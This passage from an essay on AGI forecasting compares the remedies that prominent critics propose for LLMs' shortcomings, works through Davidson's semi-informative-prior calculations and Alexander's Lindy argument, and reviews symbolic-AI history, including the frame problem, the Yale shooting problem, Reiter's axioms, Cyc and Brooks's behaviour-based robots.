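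Sutton has said that anyone who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be most of the way to understanding a human one. LeCun makes a similar point about house cats. Critics more readily describe what would count as success than what would prove them wrong, so the last column of the table below is mostly inferred from their diagnoses, not taken from commitments they have made.

| | What LLMs lack | Remedy | What would be a success | What would count against it |
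|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A way to predict what actions will do | A JEPA world model and planning | A robot clears an unfamiliar table without practice, or a car learns to drive in 20 hours | An LLM-based system does the same |
| Marcus | Reliable use of facts and rules in unfamiliar cases | Neural networks joined to symbolic reasoning | A hybrid is reliable in everyday domains where networks alone are not | A network without symbolic tools is just as reliable |
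| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Program search guided by a neural network | People run out of tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI | Larger models get there without search or adaptation |
| Sutton and Silver | Learning from their own actions | Reinforcement learning that continues in use | An agent improves for years and discovers things people didn't know | A model with fixed weights takes up new jobs as well as people do |

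Some of these remedies conflict. LeCun tells researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction, while Silver and Sutton make it central to their approach. Marcus wants to build knowledge into AI systems, which Sutton warns against in his essay. If one of them is right about the missing ingredient, at least one of the others has probably given bad advice.

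The remedies demonstrated at scale so far all use a language model. AlphaGeometry and AlphaEvolve both contain one, and reasoning training is large-scale reinforcement learning applied to a language model. Remedies without one, such as LeCun's planning robots and Sutton's continually learning networks, have public results only on small or narrow tasks.

### What surveyed researchers thought

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the AGI question, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as a judgement on LLMs, but the question covered every current approach.

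About two-thirds of the respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on robots. If half of them answered the question about AGI, the 76 percent would represent about 180 people, who may not be typical.

The survey gives Marcus some specific support. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, although it isn't clear how anyone would measure that share. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning and causal reasoning among the shortcomings. Those are closer to the complaints of LeCun, Silver and Sutton.

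AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new or not yet available. Developers have since made reasoning training and tool use routine, so "current AI approaches" no longer means the same thing. A respondent who thought reasoning training was the missing ingredient could have answered "unlikely" then and be optimistic now. Asking the question again would show how many have changed their minds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, but its 4,260 respondents answered in summer 2024, too early to measure this change.

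Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that several forecasting methods now give earlier dates for AGI. But people can expect AGI sooner either because LLMs look more promising or because they think somebody will soon find what LLMs lack. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that companies could quickly give a new method enormous computing power.

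The best-known people in the dispute still disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, LeCun told an audience in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

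### Abilities that LLMs were not supposed to acquire

LeCun has been wrong about LLMs before. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a far more powerful language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object.

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1 percent and n at 10,000, this is less than 1 in 20,000. Long answers should therefore almost always be wrong, but reasoning models often do better on hard problems when they write more. The formula holds only if a model can't recover from a mistake, and these models often backtrack after making one.

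LeCun now replies that language was always the easy part. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆*, he said that predicting words works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, and that most of the real world is much less so. He was already pointing to household robots and teenage drivers when LLMs were much weaker, so this is not just an excuse invented after the fact. But he has abandoned the claim that text can't teach a machine simple facts about physical objects. His remaining claim is about acting on such facts, particularly in new situations and with little practice.

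Even there, the evidence has begun to go against LeCun. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. Its software, π0.5, was built on a model trained on images and text, and learned to act mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. LeCun can fairly answer that it needed many hours of demonstrations and was far from reliable. That answer will get weaker if such robots come to need much less practice for each new job.

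Chollet has a stronger reply, because he agreed that something had changed. Larger LLMs made almost no progress on ARC for years, and then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on it in December 2024. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He also suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a kind of program search guided by deep learning, the remedy he had already proposed. He could be right, but OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and its staff described it as a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

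### Who gets the credit for tools

This difficulty is clearest in the dispute over neurosymbolic AI. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but nearly always failed with ten disks, which take at least 1,023 moves, even when given the procedure.

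Defenders of the models pointed out that an LLM with access to a programming language can write a few lines of code that solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus agreed. In a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", he argued that a network that uses a code interpreter for exact work is a neurosymbolic system, and that its better results show he was right.

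His opponents reply that the interpreter contains no information about the puzzle. The LLM used abilities learned from data to recognise the problem and write the program. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they couldn't write anything down, and nobody concludes from this that people need a different kind of brain.

The term "neurosymbolic" is too broad to settle the question. In a 2020 lecture, Henry Kautz, who later served on AAAI's panel, distinguished six ways of combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The loosest includes any neural network that takes in and produces symbols, which covers every LLM, even without tools. The tightest requires a symbolic reasoner inside the network, which hardly any system has.

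Marcus deserves some credit for proposing to combine neural networks with symbolic methods when Geoffrey Hinton was comparing further investment in symbolic methods to investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars. But in 2020 Marcus also asked for large stores of explicit knowledge and for models of the world that a system keeps up to date and reasons about. A code interpreter supplies neither, so tool use supports his claim that networks benefit from exact rules but is little evidence for or against the rest of his proposal.

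Marcus can also answer that supporters of scale do the same when they count reasoning training as more scale. Both sides would be easier to judge if they named the component and its expected effect in advance. For example, Marcus could predict which scores will fall when an LLM loses its interpreter. If scores fell only on long calculations, that would support a narrow version of his view, but if they fell on everyday reasoning, that would support much more of it.

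The label "world model" may soon have the same problem. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money, according to Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round*. LeCun's own claim is at least specific enough to be proved wrong. He says a world model should predict the effects of actions in an abstract representation, and should not be a simulator or a video generator. If a robot that plans by generating video learns to clear strangers' tables, its makers will probably say it has a world model, but LeCun will have been wrong about how to build one.

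## How much past failure should lower confidence

Anyone who expects AGI has to explain why about seventy years of research haven't produced it. A sceptic can say that a field that has failed for so long will probably keep failing, and an optimist can answer that most of those failures came from methods nobody relies on any more. Probability theory can show how much a failure should lower confidence under given assumptions, though it can't settle who is right. Both the failures and the optimist's answer should affect confidence less than people tend to think.

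### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, after n trials with s successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

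*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI. Each year of research is a trial, and none has succeeded. From the end of 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20 percent.

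Davidson didn't believe this figure. The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. The rule ignores the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Someone who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

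### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson's own version has four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule amounts to N = 2. Davidson chose N = 300 as his central value and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable.

The second input, the number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change that opinion. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). The successes are called virtual because the initial opinion is treated as a set of imaginary earlier trials. Setting N = 100 and v = 1 is like having already seen one success and 99 failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explainer, shows the difference v makes. After 100 real failures, a chance that began at 1/100 falls to 1/200 if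 v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A high v suits someone who has seen many similar projects and is sure how hard this one is. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

The remaining inputs are the regime start-time, before which failures don't count, and the definition of a trial. With one virtual success, the same cancelling as before gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

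m / (N + n + m − 1)

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4 percent by 2036.

If there had been no failures, the formula would give 16/315, or about 5 percent, so sixty-four years of failure lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point. The estimate was low almost entirely because of the choice of N. A person who expects a project to take centuries learns little when it isn't finished after a few decades. Failure lowers an optimist's estimate much more. For N = 10, the chance of success within sixteen years is 64 percent before any failures and 18 percent after 64 years of failure.

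Davidson concluded that past failure is a good reason to doubt a very high probability of AGI by 2036, but can't by itself justify a probability much below 5 percent. Anyone who puts it at 1 percent must either have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard, or have some other evidence.

### Restarting the count

People who think deep learning changed everything may want to ignore the years before it. Davidson considered a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. The last column uses his formula for a start in 2012, the year of AlexNet, which he didn't calculate himself.

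| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

With N = 300, ignoring 56 years of failure raises the estimated probability of success only from about 4 to about 5 percent. Then lowering N from 300 to 50 raises it from 5 to 22 percent. A new method therefore matters mainly because it makes each trial more likely to succeed, and only slightly because it lets us disregard past failures. Dismissing those failures as "the old AI" is a weak argument without a reason to expect more from each further year of work.

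Such a reason needs to be a good one, because people have thought they had one before. Suppose someone had used N = 50 for symbolic AI in 1956 and again for the revived neural networks of 1986. They would have put the chance of both periods passing without AGI, the first lasting 30 years and the second 26, at 49/79 × 49/75, or about 40 percent. Someone who used N = 300 both times would have put it at about 84 percent. By 2012 the record favoured the more cautious choice, N = 300, by about two to one. Restarting the count for a new method removes the old method's failures, but the earlier restarts that failed are still evidence about how far to trust another one.

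Davidson makes a similar correction by spreading his belief over several values of N and updating the weights as failures accumulate. If he starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the weights by 2020 are 7, 36 and 56 percent. He also considers the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. If he initially gives that a 20 percent chance, it rises only to 23 percent when the alternative is N = 300, but to 67 percent when the alternative is N = 10. So someone who starts out too optimistic about AGI can conclude, after enough failures, that it is probably impossible.

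Moving the start back has less effect if years are weighted by technological progress. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, there have been thousands of failures, and the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 drops to about 0.2 percent. But technology barely changed in most of those years. With Davidson's estimates of yearly progress as weights, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the chance with N = 300 is about 3 percent.

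### Counting work instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI offers more chances of success than one in which a few dozen do. One of Davidson's alternatives therefore counts each 1 percent increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. He adjusted the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate, about 4 percent a year, would get the same answer as before. AI was growing at about 11 percent by his preferred measure, so each year contains more trials, which raises the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

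He also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. This method, which suits the view that scale was the change that mattered, gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Combining all these approaches, with some weight on later starts and on AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8 percent chance by that year, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

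The estimate based on computing power has become outdated fastest. Davidson conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run up to 2036 would cost $100 million in computing, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Trials of this kind have therefore come much sooner than Davidson's assumption implied. This doesn't simply favour the optimists, because rapid growth adds to the number of failed trials as well as to the chances of success still to come.

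### Which past cases are comparable

The result depends heavily on N, so the source of N matters. A reference class is a group of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present one. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his work, Davidson explains how he used four reference classes.

Davidson gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Physicists knew nothing of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. He thought a record like this justified at least a 5 percent chance of AGI in the first fifty years, which means an N of no more than about 1,000. He acknowledged that he had selected examples that succeeded.

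The second class is technologies that transformed work and society. He counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, so this class supports a low probability, though less strongly once he allows for faster technological progress in modern times. He included a third class, other exciting technologies that scientists are now trying to build, because it would be odd to predict that nearly all of them will arrive soon. The last is famous mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which is solved in a given year. He considered this class the least informative, even though it had the best data.

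Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. Davidson answers the objection that his method would also give alchemy a respectable chance by saying that the inputs would differ. Alchemists started much earlier, few people now work on the problem, and it deserves a higher initial probability of being impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. These distinctions are fair, but they come from knowledge of alchemy and brains, not from the formula. He admitted that other people would choose different classes and get different numbers.

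A sceptic could choose the narrower class of AI methods whose inventors expected them to lead to general intelligence. None of the older methods did. This class looks more relevant than nuclear power, but it includes the General Problem Solver, expert systems and Rosenblatt's perceptron, which failed for different reasons. A sceptic who puts a new method in this class is claiming that whatever stopped the others is likely to stop it too. The sceptic has to defend that claim separately, because counting past failures doesn't show what caused them or whether the same causes apply to the new method.

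### Failures with a common cause

Suppose researchers have several families of methods to try. Before they start, there is a 50 percent chance that a single barrier blocks every family. If there is no such barrier, each family independently has a 20 percent chance of producing AGI. The first family's overall chance is therefore 10 percent.

Three families then fail. If the barrier exists, all three were certain to fail. If it doesn't, the chance of three failures was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. The probability that the barrier exists therefore rises from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.512), or 66 percent. The next family can work only if there is no barrier, so its chance of success is 34 percent of 20 percent, or about 7 percent.

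The chance falls from 10 to 7 percent only because a common barrier might have caused the failures. If we knew there was no such barrier, the next family would still have a 20 percent chance, however many had failed before it. For the same reason, many failures within one family are weak evidence about the others. If a hundred symbolic programs all failed because people had to write down the programs' knowledge by hand, together they count against a method that learns from data about as much as one of them would.

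If the fourth family clearly avoids the suspected barrier, its chance of success is 20 percent, which more than reverses the fall. A one-in-four chance of avoiding the barrier is enough to bring the family back to about 10 percent, and an even chance brings it to 13 percent.

This is a more useful answer to the charge of past failure than restarting the count. Papert was right that failures can have many causes, some temporary, but an inventor who can't say which cause the new method removes should accept the 7 percent. Sceptics should likewise name the barrier they have in mind, because otherwise no improvement could count as removing it.

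The example optimistically assumes that every family faces at most one common barrier. Each additional barrier that people have reason to suspect lowers the chance further.

### Could a new paradigm arrive soon?

Many critics of LLMs think that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the first claim for the sake of argument but denies that the second follows. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared in 2017, and nine years without an equally important advance suggest a wait of about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which suggests a wait of about sixteen years for an advance of that size.

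He doesn't print a formula, but his figures fit this one for the chance that the wait ends within t years, when it has already lasted a years:

t / (a + t)

For a = 9, the chance reaches 25 percent after three years and 50 percent after nine. For a = 16, it reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who insist a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years.

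His formula is Davidson's with N set to 1, so it includes no initial reason to expect a wait. Davidson calls this kind of reasoning suspect. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. Lindy's law, applied one month after the transformer appeared, would have given an even chance of something equally important appearing within the next month.

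The law works better once a wait has lasted much longer than anyone expected, and nine years isn't obviously that long. The first four advances on Alexander's list are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. The gaps are roughly 10, 43 and 7 years, averaging about 20. If N is 20 and nine years have passed, Davidson's formula gives 3/31, or about 10 percent, for the next three years, well below Alexander's 25 percent. But three gaps are very little data, and the result depends on which advances are considered big enough to include.

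Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law suggests, because the field now has far more researchers, and because AI systems may soon join in the work. This is a good point, since allowing for growth in research roughly doubled the result in Davidson's calculation. Doubling 10 percent gives 20, which is fairly close to Alexander's 25, so his figure is optimistic but not absurd.

However, the 25 percent figure is for the arrival of *some* major advance, which may not be the one that AGI requires. If only one in three such advances would be enough, the figure falls to about 8 percent. Alexander also expects companies to already have proposals they can try as soon as LLMs stop improving, though he thinks they won't risk pursuing them before then. But an undeveloped idea may need years of work before anyone can tell whether it is any good, as neural networks did. Alexander has shown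 that the wait for AGI could be short even if it needs a new paradigm, but his argument gives little reason to be confident that it will be.

### Objections to treating research as a series of trials

Some results in AI research depend on earlier ones, so it isn't much like a lottery with the same chance of winning every year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. Davidson discusses this objection in his report, and at more length in a reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

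He answers first that one can start the count later, once success became possible. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25 percent, and the probability for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 with two and 6.9 with a hundred. Success becomes less likely in the early years, so more of the fixed 25 percent falls in later ones. He argues that the result depends mainly on his choice of inputs, and that another reasonable mathematical form would change it by less than a factor of two.

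The reply fails if someone claims to know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson calculates the effect using Laplace's optimistic starting point. If one achievement is missing after 64 years of trying, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. If two independent achievements are missing, it falls to 4 percent, and with three it falls to 0.8 percent. Critics who think LLMs lack both a world model and the ability to keep learning could use this calculation to defend a very low estimate.

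Anyone who treats the missing pieces as independent would need to show that they are, and this is a strong assumption. Davidson points out that under his model, the last three problems would be no easier even if researchers had just solved 997 others. In practice, one advance often helps with several problems. Deep learning, for example, improved image and speech recognition and then transformed translation.

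A further objection is that the framework might give much the same answer for a chess grandmaster program, AGI and a machine far more intelligent than people. Davidson says the inputs should differ, but concedes that his judgements might not reflect small changes in the goal. For example, his definition of AGI requires the system to cost no more than a human doing the same work, and it is hard to believe that anyone's choice between N = 300 and N = 400 depends on that requirement.

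### What the 2021 estimate leaves out

Davidson asks his reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they are using, and that AGI hasn't arrived, but hears nothing about what the programs can do. The estimate therefore leaves out the successes and failures of particular methods, expert opinion, and any measurement of how fast systems are improving.

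This was deliberate, because Davidson wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He thought his near-term figures were too high for anyone who could see how far the systems of the time were from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. In the simpler version with N = 300, the estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, mainly because fewer years remain, while the chance for any single year hardly changes.

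Evidence about what AI systems can do may matter far more than the count of failures. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2036 starts at 3 percent, and a system then produces a result that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't. The odds rise from 3:97 to 30:97, and the probability to about 24 percent. If the result is only twice as likely, the probability rises to about 6 percent. A high benchmark score that a narrow program could also have achieved should leave the estimate close to 3 percent.

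## Whether a proposed cure removes the flaw: four cases from symbolic AI

A method that avoids whatever stopped its predecessors deserves more confidence than one that doesn't. But inventors nearly always believe their own method avoids it, and they can usually show a program doing something no earlier program did. Five questions help check whether they are right.

Did anyone state the flaw before the cure existed? If not, the inventor may have picked a flaw to suit the method. Did the cure act on that flaw, or only on something that resembles it? Did the difficulty move elsewhere, perhaps to the person who prepares the program's input? Did the improvement come from the cure, or from a faster computer or an easier task? Did the improvement hold on a wider range of tasks?

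Symbolic AI is a good place to apply these questions because its researchers proposed many cures, and the results of several are now clear.

### A logic for things that stay the same

McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem years before anyone had a convincing cure. Programmers wanted a single rule that facts stay as they are unless something changes them, instead of a separate sentence for each thing an action left unchanged.

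Classical logic can't express such a rule because adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion. Suppose a program concludes that a red chair is still red after somebody moves it. If the program then receives the premise that the person moved it into a pot of blue paint, it has to withdraw the conclusion. Around 1980, McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow this. In McCarthy's version, called circumscription, the programmer writes that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and the logic assumes no more abnormality than the other premises require.

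For several years many researchers assumed that this would solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested it with what is now called the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The premises are that loading a gun makes it loaded and that a shot from a loaded gun kills. No premise gives waiting any effect, so the person should be dead at the end.

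In the story everyone expects, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person. This needs one abnormality, because the person doesn't stay alive. In another story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. This also needs just one abnormality, because the gun doesn't stay loaded. Nothing in the logic favors either story, so only the conclusions they share follow, and these don't settle whether the person is dead.

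Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two rival logics, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. McCarthy accepted the point. In a message preserved by SAILDART (1986), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, he wrote that circumscription and his abnormality rules didn't always produce the intended results together, and that he wasn't yet sure which to change.

Other researchers soon proposed repairs. One was to prefer the story in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer because the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott objected that people had chosen this preference because it produced the answer they already knew, so the logic only formalized a theory they had reached by other means. The preference also isn't always sensible. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer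 loaded.

Circumscription was meant to cure a flaw that people had stated clearly in advance, but it failed on an example with three actions. Anyone could have tried that example years earlier. Hanks and McDermott thought hardly anyone had because logicians were studying the technical properties of their systems, while people with practical problems used default rules by intuition and hoped the logicians would eventually justify them.

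### Listing the causes

In 1991 Ray Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a cure that worked. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, explain how. For each fact F that can change, the programmer lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false, and then assumes that the lists are complete. This gives one rule for each fact, called a successor-state axiom:

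F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) or [F(s) and not N(a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P(a, s) means the action makes F true, and N(a, s) means it makes F false. So F is true afterwards exactly when the action made it true or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

For example, a vase is broken after an action if somebody dropped it and it was fragile, if a bomb exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action didn't repair it. Nobody has to state separately that other events, such as phone calls and elections, don't break the vase.

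The Yale shooting problem disappears too. Nothing in the example unloads the gun, so under the rule it is loaded after an action if that action loaded it or if it was already loaded. Waiting therefore leaves it loaded, and the shot kills the person. The other story is impossible because it requires the gun to become unloaded.

With 10 actions and 20 facts that can change, the old method may need 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 frame axioms, because each pair of action and fact can require one axiom for the fact staying true and another for it staying false. Reiter's method needs 20 successor-state axioms, one for each fact, and they stay fairly short because each mentions only the actions that affect its fact. It also needs statements of when each action is possible and statements that the actions are different from one another.

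Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's title. It requires every action to have a definite outcome and the programmer to have included every cause. Researchers have since worked on cases with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

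Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same, but not of inferring it efficiently. To find out which of 20 facts hold after 50 actions, a program may have to make 1,000 small deductions, nearly all of which show only that a fact has not changed. Thielscher proposed rules that update a description of the whole situation by removing what an action makes false and adding what it makes true. Many practical programs already did something similar, changing the facts that an action affected and leaving the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

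### When to stop thinking

Philosophers had meanwhile found a harder problem under the same name. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduced it with a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery was in a room with a time bomb. The battery was on a wagon, so R1 pulled the wagon out of the room. The bomb was on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

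The first robot's designers built a second one that worked out the implications of its actions before doing anything. It was still working through them when the bomb went off. The third robot could tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it was still identifying all the irrelevant ones when its bomb exploded, according to the summary of the story in Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010).

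Reiter's axioms would not have saved the third robot. They can state in one line that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, but the robot still has to think to ask about the bomb. A robot that knows millions of facts can't check them all after every action, as a program with 20 facts can, and the sleeping-dog strategy only helps if the robot already knows which facts to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and doesn't notice the spoon in the cup. Which changes matter also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now clear.

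The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. Anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant when they decide what to believe, as it might in science. He described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Fodor's puzzle was how a machine could work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, but that doesn't solve the puzzle, because a person chose those two words.

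The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a better reply in *So How Does the Mind Work*. He argued that Fodor was comparing machines with what the whole scientific community had achieved over millennia, which is far more than common sense requires. McDermott had similarly pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Fodor answered, correctly, that human limitations don't explain how people manage to draw the boundary in roughly the right place. But the replies still make the goal much easier, because a machine with common sense would only have to notice about as much as people do.

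Fodor also gave an example that explains why Reiter's solution looks so tidy. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. No programmer would include fridgeons, because the programmer already knows which facts are worth describing. Someone who gives a program 20 facts and a list of causes has made most of the judgments about relevance before the program starts.

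Reiter's method solves the problem McCarthy and Hayes described, but it does almost nothing to help Dennett's robots. Someone who heard in 1991 that the frame problem had a solution could easily have thought machines were much closer to common sense.

### Cyc and a million hand-written rules

By 1984, brittleness was a well-known flaw of expert systems, and their lack of common-sense knowledge looked like a problem that effort could solve. That year Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to cure the flaw by giving computers the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and they stop buying things once they die.

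Lenat knew that people couldn't enter everything. He planned to spend about ten years writing down enough for Cyc to understand ordinary text. He expected that at some point in the mid-1990s, it would become more efficient to let Cyc read and ask questions than to keep entering knowledge by hand, and that Cyc would mostly teach itself after that. This was a good forecast in one respect, because it was specific about what would change and roughly when.

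In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years and produced about a million hand-written axioms, which is 10,000 per person-year, or about five an hour. In "Cyc: Obituary for the Greatest Monument to Logical AGI", a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is 15,000 assertions per person-year.

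This figure rose by only half, but it should have risen far more if Cyc had started teaching itself. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since an assertion can be anything from a single fact to a general rule. Even so, a machine that learned mainly by reading should not have needed another 1,900 years of human work.

The knowledge also created new difficulties. A large collection of facts contains contradictions, such as "vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire." Cyc's developers dealt with these by dividing its knowledge into contexts, so that Dracula can be a vampire in fiction. But then the system has to select the contexts that apply to each question, which is the relevance problem again. General-purpose reasoning over so many axioms was also far too slow. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, Lenat described more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules that his team also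 had to write to speed it up.

It is hard to tell what the common-sense knowledge contributed to Cyc's practical uses, because its engineers also added specialised knowledge for each customer. A 2003 trial offers a little evidence. Three teams entered about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into their systems, which were then tested on unseen exam questions. Cycorp, which had taken over Cyc, came last, although its system had by far the most general knowledge. Chemistry exams may not need much common sense, so the result isn't decisive, but the general knowledge didn't visibly help with a new subject.

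Outsiders could have seen some of this earlier. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the project in 1994 with about a hundred everyday questions. He managed to try only a few, and Cyc lacked the facts to answer several of those. One visit can't settle how much a system knows, but questions its builders haven't seen are a better test than a demonstration they have prepared.

Lenat's team pursued a clear goal with the same method for about forty years, and the predicted change to self-teaching didn't come. The money and labour at least make this outcome more informative than the failure of a small project, whose supporters can say that nobody tried hard enough.

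### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks thought the problem was having a large description of the world at all. Earlier mobile robots looked at their surroundings, built a model, planned with it and then moved, which made them very slow. In 1979 the Stanford Cart took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs because it stopped after every metre or so to work out where everything was.

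From the mid-1980s Brooks built robots at MIT with layered control systems, in which each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no part of the robot kept a description of the whole room. Brooks thought that the world was its own best model, since a robot can look to find out where a chair is.

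His student Jonathan Connell later built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach out when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. No part of Herbert had a plan for fetching a can. Because the robot had no database of facts to update, the frame problem in logic didn't arise.

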